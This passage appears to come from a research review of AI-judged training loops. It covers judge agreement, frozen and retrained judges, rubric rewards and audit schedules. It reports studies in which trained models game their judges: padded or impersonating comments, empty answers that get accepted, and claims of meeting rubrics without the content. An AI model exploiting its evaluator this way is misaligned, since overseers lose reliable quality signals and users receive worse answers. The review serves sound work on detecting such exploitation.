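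The judge seemed to improve throughout when compared with GPT-4. Each round's judge scored seven answers written by the original Llama model, and the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the highest- or lowest-scoring answer was better. Agreement rose from 60.1% in round 1 to 64.5% in round 4 with ties counted as half, and from 68.8% to 79.3% with ties excluded.

This test is closer to training in one respect, because the loop also builds its pairs from high- and low-scoring answers. But each judge chose its own pairs, so the test changed from round to round. On 170 pairs that stayed the same, agreement with GPT-4 ranged from 55% to 59% with no clear trend. The baseline without a meta-judge reached 64.4% agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs in round 4, almost the same as meta-rewarding, although its agreement with humans was lower than at the start. GPT-4 also decided the win rates, so both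 rising measures could reflect its biases.

The most precise before-and-after measurement of a self-judge's agreement with people comes from a later study of moral argument, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). The researchers trained Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical perspective, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The training update favoured the arguments the model preferred.

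The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments with quality scores from crowdworkers. Agreement depended heavily on the gap between the two scores. When the scores differed by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained judge chose the argument with the higher human score in 55.0% of the pairs on which it gave a consistent verdict. When the scores differed by more than 0.75, it did so in 93.3%. A model with 31 billion parameters did only slightly better, with 57.1% and 95.0%. Some errors on close pairs probably come from noise in the human scores, but a self-judging loop whose outputs become similar in quality could still end up with labels close to random.

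On the 6,433 pairs that the judge decided consistently both before and after training, it chose the human favourite 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.5 to +0.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that training hardly changed agreement on those pairs.

But the comparison leaves out pairs without a consistent verdict, and their share rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Before training, the judge decided about 9,975 pairs and was right on 78.5% of them. After training, it still decided 6,433 of those pairs but no longer decided the other 3,540 or so, on which it had been right about 71% of the time. If undecided pairs count as half right, agreement was 69.0% before training and at most 68.7% afterwards, even if the judge was right on every pair it newly decided. If it was right on 71% of those new pairs, agreement would be about 66%.

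The policy changed in ways that the test of the judge could not show. Its arguments used "must" and "should" much more often, and its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas changed less often when the options were reordered (6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%). But its moral judgement did not improve. Its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it more often went along with a user's one-sided framing of a problem.

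The judge also seemed to rely on different qualities when it judged the policy's own arguments. On human-written arguments, its overall verdict most often matched its separate verdict on rhetoric. On the policy's arguments, its overall verdict matched the one on rhetoric least often, and most often matched its verdict on whether an argument dealt with objections and helped to resolve the issue. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that only the policy's own outputs can show which qualities the judge relies on during training. No human evaluated those outputs, so it is unknown whether the judge agreed with people more or less on them than on human-written arguments.

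### From other people's answers to the loop's own labels

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of loop and directly compared a judge's benchmark score with the quality of its training labels. It trained one model (the challenger) to write difficult tasks and another (the solver) to answer them. The judge, a separate reward model, scored the answers and was retrained every round.

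To avoid learning from its own verdicts, the judge was trained on two kinds of answer pairs whose ranking was fixed in advance. In one kind, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, rose steadily from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten rounds. The gain was concentrated in hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on these rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. The gain on hard pairs is useful because a judge that favors polished style is easy to exploit.

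To check the training labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each training pair. Its choices matched 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels in round 1, but only 21.1% of the subtask labels. The judge trained on equal numbers of each, so by this measure only about 55% of its training labels were right. By the later rounds, agreement had fallen to about 66% for the solver-over-challenger labels and risen to between 70% and 80% for the subtask labels. RM-Bench accuracy rose throughout, even when nearly half the labels appeared to be wrong.

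Retraining the judge did help the solver. A version with a frozen judge performed about as well for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The results on checkable tasks are stronger evidence, because models graded the open-ended ones. Neither these results nor RM-Bench measures how often the judge ranked the solver's current answers as people would.

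Human checks of a loop's own training pairs are rarer. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), one rater labelled 20 pairs from each of four rounds. The rater agreed with the judge on 90% of pairs in round 3, 80% in round 6, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. The researchers attribute the decline to near-ties, as the coach's answers became uniformly competent. That is plausible, but 20 pairs per round are too few to establish a trend, and a single rater gives no measure of how often humans agree with each other. Even so, the audit checks the labels the loop trained on, which a comparison with hundreds of ranked Open Assistant answers cannot do.

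Agreement on other people's answers can show that a judge has kept a general ability to tell good answers from bad, and a large fall would be a good reason to stop the loop. It cannot show how accurate the training labels were, because those depend on the policy's outputs as well as the judge. An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose people label a sample of the loop's own pairs in rounds 2 and 3, and the developers run both rounds' judges on both samples:

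| | Agreement on round 2 pairs | Agreement on round 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 judge | 80% | 68% |
| Round 3 judge | 82% | 74% |

The round 3 judge is better than the round 2 judge on both samples, and it would probably also do better on a set of human-ranked answers. But in the loop, each judge labeled only the pairs from its own round, and agreement on those labels fell from 80% to 74% because the pairs became harder for the judge by more than it improved.

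## Experiments where the right answer is known

Audits of a training loop's own outputs are usually small because people have to label each output. On tasks such as school mathematics, a program can check every output against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge sees. Researchers can then measure the judge's errors at every step of training without human labels.

### What an answer key can measure

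An answer key also makes changes in agreement easier to interpret. The answer to a sum is either right or wrong, so near-ties and differences in taste cannot explain a fall in agreement. If the judge is frozen, a lasting rise in its false-positive rate therefore suggests that the model being trained is exploiting the judge's errors.

The checking program can make mistakes too. In Wang's experiments with frozen judges, which provide much of the evidence below, the program at first counted an answer as correct only if it followed a required marker. Some policies dropped the marker during training, so the program scored correct answers as wrong. Wang then rescored the saved runs with a looser rule. Even so, of 300 answers that the judge accepted but the program scored as wrong under the looser rule, 17 were correct.

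Many judges are lenient before any policy has trained against them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, describes a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Others are strict, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on tasks in which a model operates a computer, and 88% of their errors were false positives. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% when a task took more than 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots.

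These rates are hard to apply to matters of taste. An essay has no answer key, so whether the judge was wrong to accept it depends on whose judgment we treat as correct. An answer key also checks only the final answer, which a policy can reach through flawed reasoning, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They also warn that on subjective tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering answers from sound ones, which would make exploitation worse than in mathematics. But exploitation could also do less damage on these tasks, since an essay that exploits the judge may still be decent, while a wrong answer in mathematics is useless. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest using a stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth on subjective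 tasks.

### Small policies and frozen judges

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The main judges were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the trained model's solution, but not the correct answer. It assessed whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

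Wang trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The policy generates several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each step used eight problems, with eight answers to each. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that each judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

The table gives the results for the smaller policy. The false-positive rates come from answers sampled during training, and the last two columns come from 200 held-out problems.

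| Judge | False-positive rate, start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Judge accepts, start → step 150 | Correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

The last two columns give an upper limit on each judge's agreement with the answer key. At step 150, the 3B judge accepted 91% of answers but only 25% were correct, so it was wrong about at least 66% of them. Its agreement was therefore at most 34%, down from at most 76% at the start. The 1.5B judge accepted nearly every answer, so its agreement fell to about 9%. The upper limit for the 7B judge fell only from 86% to 75%.

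The results were similar for the larger policy. It answered 61% of held-out questions correctly at the start, and 61%, 59% and 43% at the end of training with the 7B, 3B and 1.5B judges. The judges' false-positive rates rose to 0.54, 0.78 and 0.98, respectively.

The 7B judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children drawing pictures, scoring it 0.82 out of 1. The policy correctly worked out that the children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Ordinary mistakes like this were typical. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was a wrong plan in 127 cases, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The policies had not found a strange string of symbols that fooled the judge, and with the judges in the table, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. A labeller who only skimmed for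 odd or padded answers would probably have missed these wrong answers.

Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, to check whether the judge had caused the lack of progress. The larger policy's held-out accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9) and might not have improved much under any reward in 150 steps. But its accuracy did not collapse when the reward was correct, so its fall to 9% under the 1.5B judge seems to come from the judge. The control had only two runs per policy.

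A team tracking only the accuracy of sampled answers could have missed all this. During training, the policy samples its answers with some randomness, and the accuracy of those samples rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge that Wang tested. At step 50 under the 3B judge, sampled accuracy on held-out problems was up 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. When each policy gave its single most likely answer, the gains were only 0.4 and 3.5 points, both within sampling error. Training had mostly made the policies' random samples more like the answers they were already most likely to give. Audits therefore need the same sampling settings in every round, and checking the most likely answers separately helps.

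### The same pattern when a model judges itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar split when one model both wrote and judged answers to GSM8K problems. After two rounds of DPO, the share of answers that Qwen3-4B accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The original judge, from before training, accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy wrote at the start and 89% of the wrong answers it wrote later. Because the judge was the same in both cases, this increase came from policy shift and not judge change.

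Other models made the same mistakes. Zhou used a panel of judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel's false-positive rate still rose from 44% to 65%, averaged over three runs. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

Zhou also derives a limit on how far the judge score can exceed the truth. Subtracting the share of good outputs, q, from the earlier formula for the judge score gives

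judge score − q = (1 − q) × false-positive rate − q × false-negative rate

which can never be more than 1 − q. A policy that is right 20% of the time can mislead its judge by up to 80 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can do so by at most 10. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning. When it could reason, it got 76% to 88% of answers right, and the judge score exceeded the truth by only 9 to 13 points. Loops on tasks that the policy usually fails therefore need the closest watch.

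A prompt telling the judge to rework the problem left its false-positive rate at 72%, while one requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's lowered the rate to about 1%. The second prompt works only if the judge can solve the problem and there is one answer to match, so it offers little help with essays.

Exploitation also depends partly on chance. It appeared in three of five otherwise identical runs with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

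### How often to audit

Wang recorded how quickly each judge's false-positive rate rose from its starting value towards 100%. The table shows the typical step at which the rate had risen 30% of the way, and the step in each run at which it had risen halfway.

| Policy | Judge | 30% of the way | Halfway, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 14 | 18, 21 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 17 | 21, 23, 27, 34 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 49 | 119; never in three runs |
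| 1.5B | 1.5B | 17 | 20, 22 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 23 | 30, 34, 41, 45 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 45 | 51, 88, 90; never in one run |

If audits had run every 50 steps, the first would have come too late in all 12 runs with the two smaller judges. An audit every ten steps would have allowed one or two checks before the halfway point under the 1.5B judge, and two to four under the 3B judge. Under the 7B judge, an audit every 25 steps would have been enough to catch the rise before the halfway point.

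A weak judge fails faster and also needs larger audits to catch the failure early. At the 30% mark, the 1.5B judge's false-positive rate for the smaller policy had risen from 45% to 61%, and the 7B judge's from 16% to 41%. Under the earlier sample-size formula, an audit needs about 140 labelled wrong answers to detect the 1.5B judge's change, but only about 47 to detect the 7B judge's.

The step numbers will not transfer to other training loops because they depend on the training settings. Wang used 64 answers per step and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a different learning rate would also change the pace. KL divergence from the starting policy, which measures how far the policy has moved, does not give a universal schedule either. The smaller policy under the 3B judge reached the 30% mark at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats, and the larger policy under the 7B judge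 reached it at 14 to 16 nats.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to estimate the timing before training starts. They studied empty answers that some judges accept, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". These were too rare in the policy's natural output to be exploited within 300 steps, so the researchers planted 14 such patterns in its fine-tuning data. They then calculated each pattern's exposure:

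exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

Exposure is the number of times per step that the judge initially rewards a pattern. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. It first exploited the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in only six. Exploitation began after the judge had rewarded the pattern 234 to 804 times.

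Suppose a loop produces 256 outputs per step, 2% of them show a certain pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The judge then rewards the pattern about 3 times per step. At that rate, 234 to 804 rewards would take roughly 76 to 262 steps. The real number of steps would be lower, because each reward makes the pattern more common. The first audit should therefore come well before step 76.

The same arithmetic may explain why Wang's policies came to exploit their judges so quickly. They did it with ordinary wrong answers, which already made up most of their output. The 1.5B judge initially accepted about 22 wrong answers per step from the smaller policy. At that rate, the arithmetic gives 10 to 36 steps, and the policy reached the 30% mark at step 14. The 7B judge accepted about 8 per step, which gives roughly 30 to 100 steps, and the policy reached the mark at step 49. The match could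 be a coincidence, since the two studies used different learning rates and definitions of exploitation.

Exploitation also depends on problem difficulty. Lyu and colleagues saw it in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO weights each answer by the difference between its reward and the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets a weight of 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On hard problems, an accepted empty answer is often the only one with a reward, so it affects training much more than it would on easy problems. Drawing extra audit samples from hard prompts would cover the cases where exploitation is likely to start.

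Audits are still needed after one weakness is fixed. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and in every run the policy then exploited another. Exposure had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

### Judge quality or the gap between policy and judge

Researchers disagree about what determines the damage. Some think it depends on the capability gap, and that a judge fails when the policy is nearly as capable as the judge or more capable. Others think the judge's own quality matters most, whatever the policy. The answer affects when a team should replace its judge. If the gap determines the damage, an unchanged judge that worked for one policy may fail for a stronger one.

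In Google DeepMind's work on debate training, Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

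The reward kept rising, but the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Debate adds a critic, the same model in a second role, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both sides. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy trained on the answer key peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every debate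 with very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit their length.

The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it scored one at a time, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Training loops that rely on pairwise comparisons may have the same problem, although this was one experiment on one kind of task.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. This result fits the gap account, but it fits the other account equally well, because a weaker judge is also a worse judge. An experiment has to vary the policy as well to tell the two accounts apart.

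Wang did this by comparing combinations of policy and judge. The measure of judge quality was AUC, the chance that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The judge's lead over the policy was then

lead = log-odds of the judge's AUC − log-odds of the policy's accuracy

If the size of a judge's lead determines how quickly its agreement with humans declines, a judge with a larger lead should keep agreeing with them for at least as long. Wang chose two pairs of combinations in advance to test this.

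| Pair | Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Typical halfway step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 |

In both pairs, the better judge took longer to fail, even though it had a smaller lead and faced a stronger policy. It lasted 3.5 times as long as the other judge in the first pair and 1.9 times as long in the second.

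The evidence across all 12 combinations is less clear. The false-positive rate covered less of the distance to 100% under judges with a higher AUC (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so 12 combinations are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon exploitation began. Many combinations also shared a judge or a policy, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

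Wang's experiment also hardly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy has outgrown its judge. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired the 1.5B policy with a 0.6B judge from a newer family, but that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did, so even this pair did not test a clear gap in ability. The 0.6B judge reached the 30% mark at step 18, compared with step 17 for the 1.5B judge. This shows no sign that the difference in size mattered, but both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so the smaller one had little room to do worse.

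A judge's size is a poor guide to its quality. With the smaller policy, three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false-positive rates of 0.47 (Qwen2.5), 0.76 (Llama 3.1) and 0.89 (OLMo 2). A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can also mislead. Lyu and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned to check answers with the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

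This suggests that both accounts are approximations. Training responds to how often the policy produces a particular kind of wrong answer and how often the judge accepts it. A better judge usually accepts fewer wrong answers, which may be why judge quality predicted the damage fairly well in Wang's runs. A stronger policy makes fewer errors, but they may be more convincing. The useful number for a team running a training loop is the judge's false-positive rate on the current policy's wrong answers.

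### How long a fine-tuned judge stays accurate

If the judge has fallen behind, a team can retrain it on newer outputs. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They divided nine open models into an older group that solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition problems and a newer group that solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong response from the same model, so the answer key determined the correct choice. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as correct only if it chose the right response both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

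Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models as judges, each with three training methods. All nine judges trained on the older models' responses did worse on the newer models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The average drop was 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the same three models without fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues take the fine-tuned judges' drop as evidence that judges are not future-proof, but most of it seems to come from the newer responses being harder to judge, and would have happened however recent the training data was.

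Retraining still helped, as judges trained on newer responses did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those responses than judges trained on older ones. On older responses, they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better, so retraining does little harm there. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the drops on newer responses were at most 1.8 points, and the gains from retraining were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

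Retraining a judge from scratch takes a lot of resources, so the researchers also tried continual training, in which a judge trained on older responses is then trained for one pass on newer ones. The table shows accuracy on newer responses, with DPO as the training method.

| Judge | Older responses only | Older, then newer | Newer responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
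| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

In Singh and colleagues' accuracy figures, judges trained from scratch on only newer responses were still about 4 points better than continually trained judges in all three cases. This contradicts their conclusion that continual training largely removes the advantage of starting from scratch. Their chart seems to show how much the continually trained judge gained over the old judge instead of how far it was from the new one. Continual training did narrow the difference between a judge's accuracy on older and newer responses, but for two of the three judges this was mainly because accuracy on the older ones fell. The comparison is also uneven because the judges trained from scratch had three passes over the newer responses.

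The judges also did better on questions they had seen in training, even when the responses were new. On unseen questions, accuracy was lower in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A gold set that shares prompts with the judge's training data can therefore make the judge look more accurate than it is. Teams that retrain their judge can avoid this by keeping the gold set's prompts out of the training data.

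Frequently retraining the judge can also do harm if the new labels come from inside the training loop. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) simulated a policy that writes strings of four symbols. There are only 4,096 possible strings, each with a known quality, so Sarr could compare the judge with the truth on every one. When the judge updated on the policy's outputs as often as the policy updated, the judge's rank correlation with true quality fell to 0.449, while its scores for the policy kept rising. When the judge updated a tenth as often, the correlation ended at 0.674, and the policy's average quality was 1.91 instead of 1.59.

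A frozen judge kept its correlation of 0.718, but the policy's quality reached only 1.61. The best practical result, 1.98, came from updating the judge slowly and occasionally correcting it with a small sample of true labels.

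## Training runs checked by stronger judges

Most tasks that need a judge have no answer key, so some researchers have one or more stronger models re-score saved checkpoints of the policy. This reference panel stands in for human labellers and takes no part in training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the panel's score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. But this conclusion depends on the panel being right where it disagrees with the training judge, and training keeps changing the outputs they both score.

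### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. In each field they ran the same training twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared both judges with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

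Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions per field, and the training judge and the panel marked the answers. The researchers then looked at newly credited criteria, which are those the training judge marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel models rejected it:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

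Suppose the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. All three panel models reject four of them, and only two of the models reject another two criteria. The exploitation rate is 40%, because a credit stands if at least one panel model approves it. Counting only new credits separates the effects of current training from mistakes the judge was already making when it graded the untrained policy.

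| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% → 65% | Upward |
| Science | Weak | 63% → 75% | Upward |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21% | None |
| Science | Strong | 19–28% | None |

With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

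The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria early in training and 39 are wrong, the rate is 39%. If it later newly credits only 60 and 39 are wrong, the rate is 65%, because real improvements have become rarer. Mahmoud and colleagues write that training produced more of the same kinds of error, which suggests that the number of errors grew too. A team using this measure should still plot the number of incorrect credits next to the rate.

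The researchers also sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. People with time to check only a few criteria could start with those that have several parts.

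HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided an outside check. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. This late fall is modest and comes from a single training run. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics, so no humans graded the answers.

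### How closely the panel matches people

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel by comparing its verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on met and unmet criteria.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
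| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's agreement with the experts is within the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders. But the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so in the strong-judge runs the panel gave a second opinion but not a clearly more accurate one. The flat exploitation rate in those runs could mean that exploitation was rare, or that the policy was exploiting errors that the strong judge and the panel share.

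The experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not show how well the panel matches people on a trained policy's answers. The panel may do worse on those, as the weak judge did. The weak judge was four to six points behind the panel on the answers the experts marked, but by the end of training the whole panel rejected 65% to 75% of its new credits. A judge can therefore do nearly as well as the panel on ordinary answers and much worse on answers from a policy trained to raise its scores.

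The true exploitation rates could be higher or lower than those Mahmoud and colleagues report. They call their rates a lower bound because one panel model's approval is enough for a credit to stand. That would be true if unanimous rejections were almost always right, but with a macro-F1 of about 80, the panel probably rejected some criteria that experts would have credited.

### When the rubric is at fault

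A panel that marks answers against the training rubric cannot reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

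On a 1–7 scale, the panel without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower overall. The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

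The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have contributed to this result, because they told the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The untrained model's advantage was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, at 0.2 points overall. No human compared the two sets of answers, so it is unclear which of the panel's verdicts people would agree with.

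*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with criteria that physicians had written. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score its answers. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The same judge produced both sets of scores, so the difference comes from the criteria.

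In a repeat of the experiment, the score on the consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A team that waited until step 200 to compare answers without the training rubric would have missed most of the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to rubrics that leave out important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points, which lets a policy make up for a missed diagnosis with easy extras. When the second study's researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for meeting a whole group of criteria, the final score on the consensus criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Adding up points therefore seems to explain part of the loss, but the score was still far below the untrained model's.

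### Checks that need no stronger judge

A panel of three models has to mark 900 answers at each checkpoint in Mahmoud and colleagues' set-up. They therefore also tested the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

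gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without help, the answers it would write if it could see the rubric. For example, if the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.4, so each token is typically about two thirds as likely without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they are good even before training. In medicine, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest reward that the policy trained with the weak judge earned without it.

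Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, but a team watching only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop. A team can recognise such a peak only after passing it, so it needs to keep earlier checkpoints.

The gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so it cannot detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet the panel that judged without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

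Regrading answers under stricter instructions is another check that takes little work. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers from a teacher that could see the rubrics, then trained it by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, many of its answers to science questions included claims to contain a derivation or satisfy the rubric but lacked the required content. Phrase matching flagged such claims in 75% of 4,096 answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit that the quotations did not support lowered it to 0.40.

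The judge could therefore detect much of the missing content once its instructions included checking for it. But someone had to notice the exploit before writing those instructions, so regrading is mainly useful for measuring exploits that are already known.

The effect of the stricter instructions on honest answers is also unclear. A comparison model's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the researchers regraded only the 1.7% of its answers that the phrase matching had flagged. The size of the correction may also depend on the regrader. With similar instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored two models trained by the same general method at 0.68 and 0.82 on held-out science questions, although these may have been different checkpoints.

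The training scores also showed a warning sign. At step 600, the judge gave all eight answers full marks on 41% of questions. Identical scores provide no signal for training the policy to favor one answer over another, and a team can count these ties without using another model.

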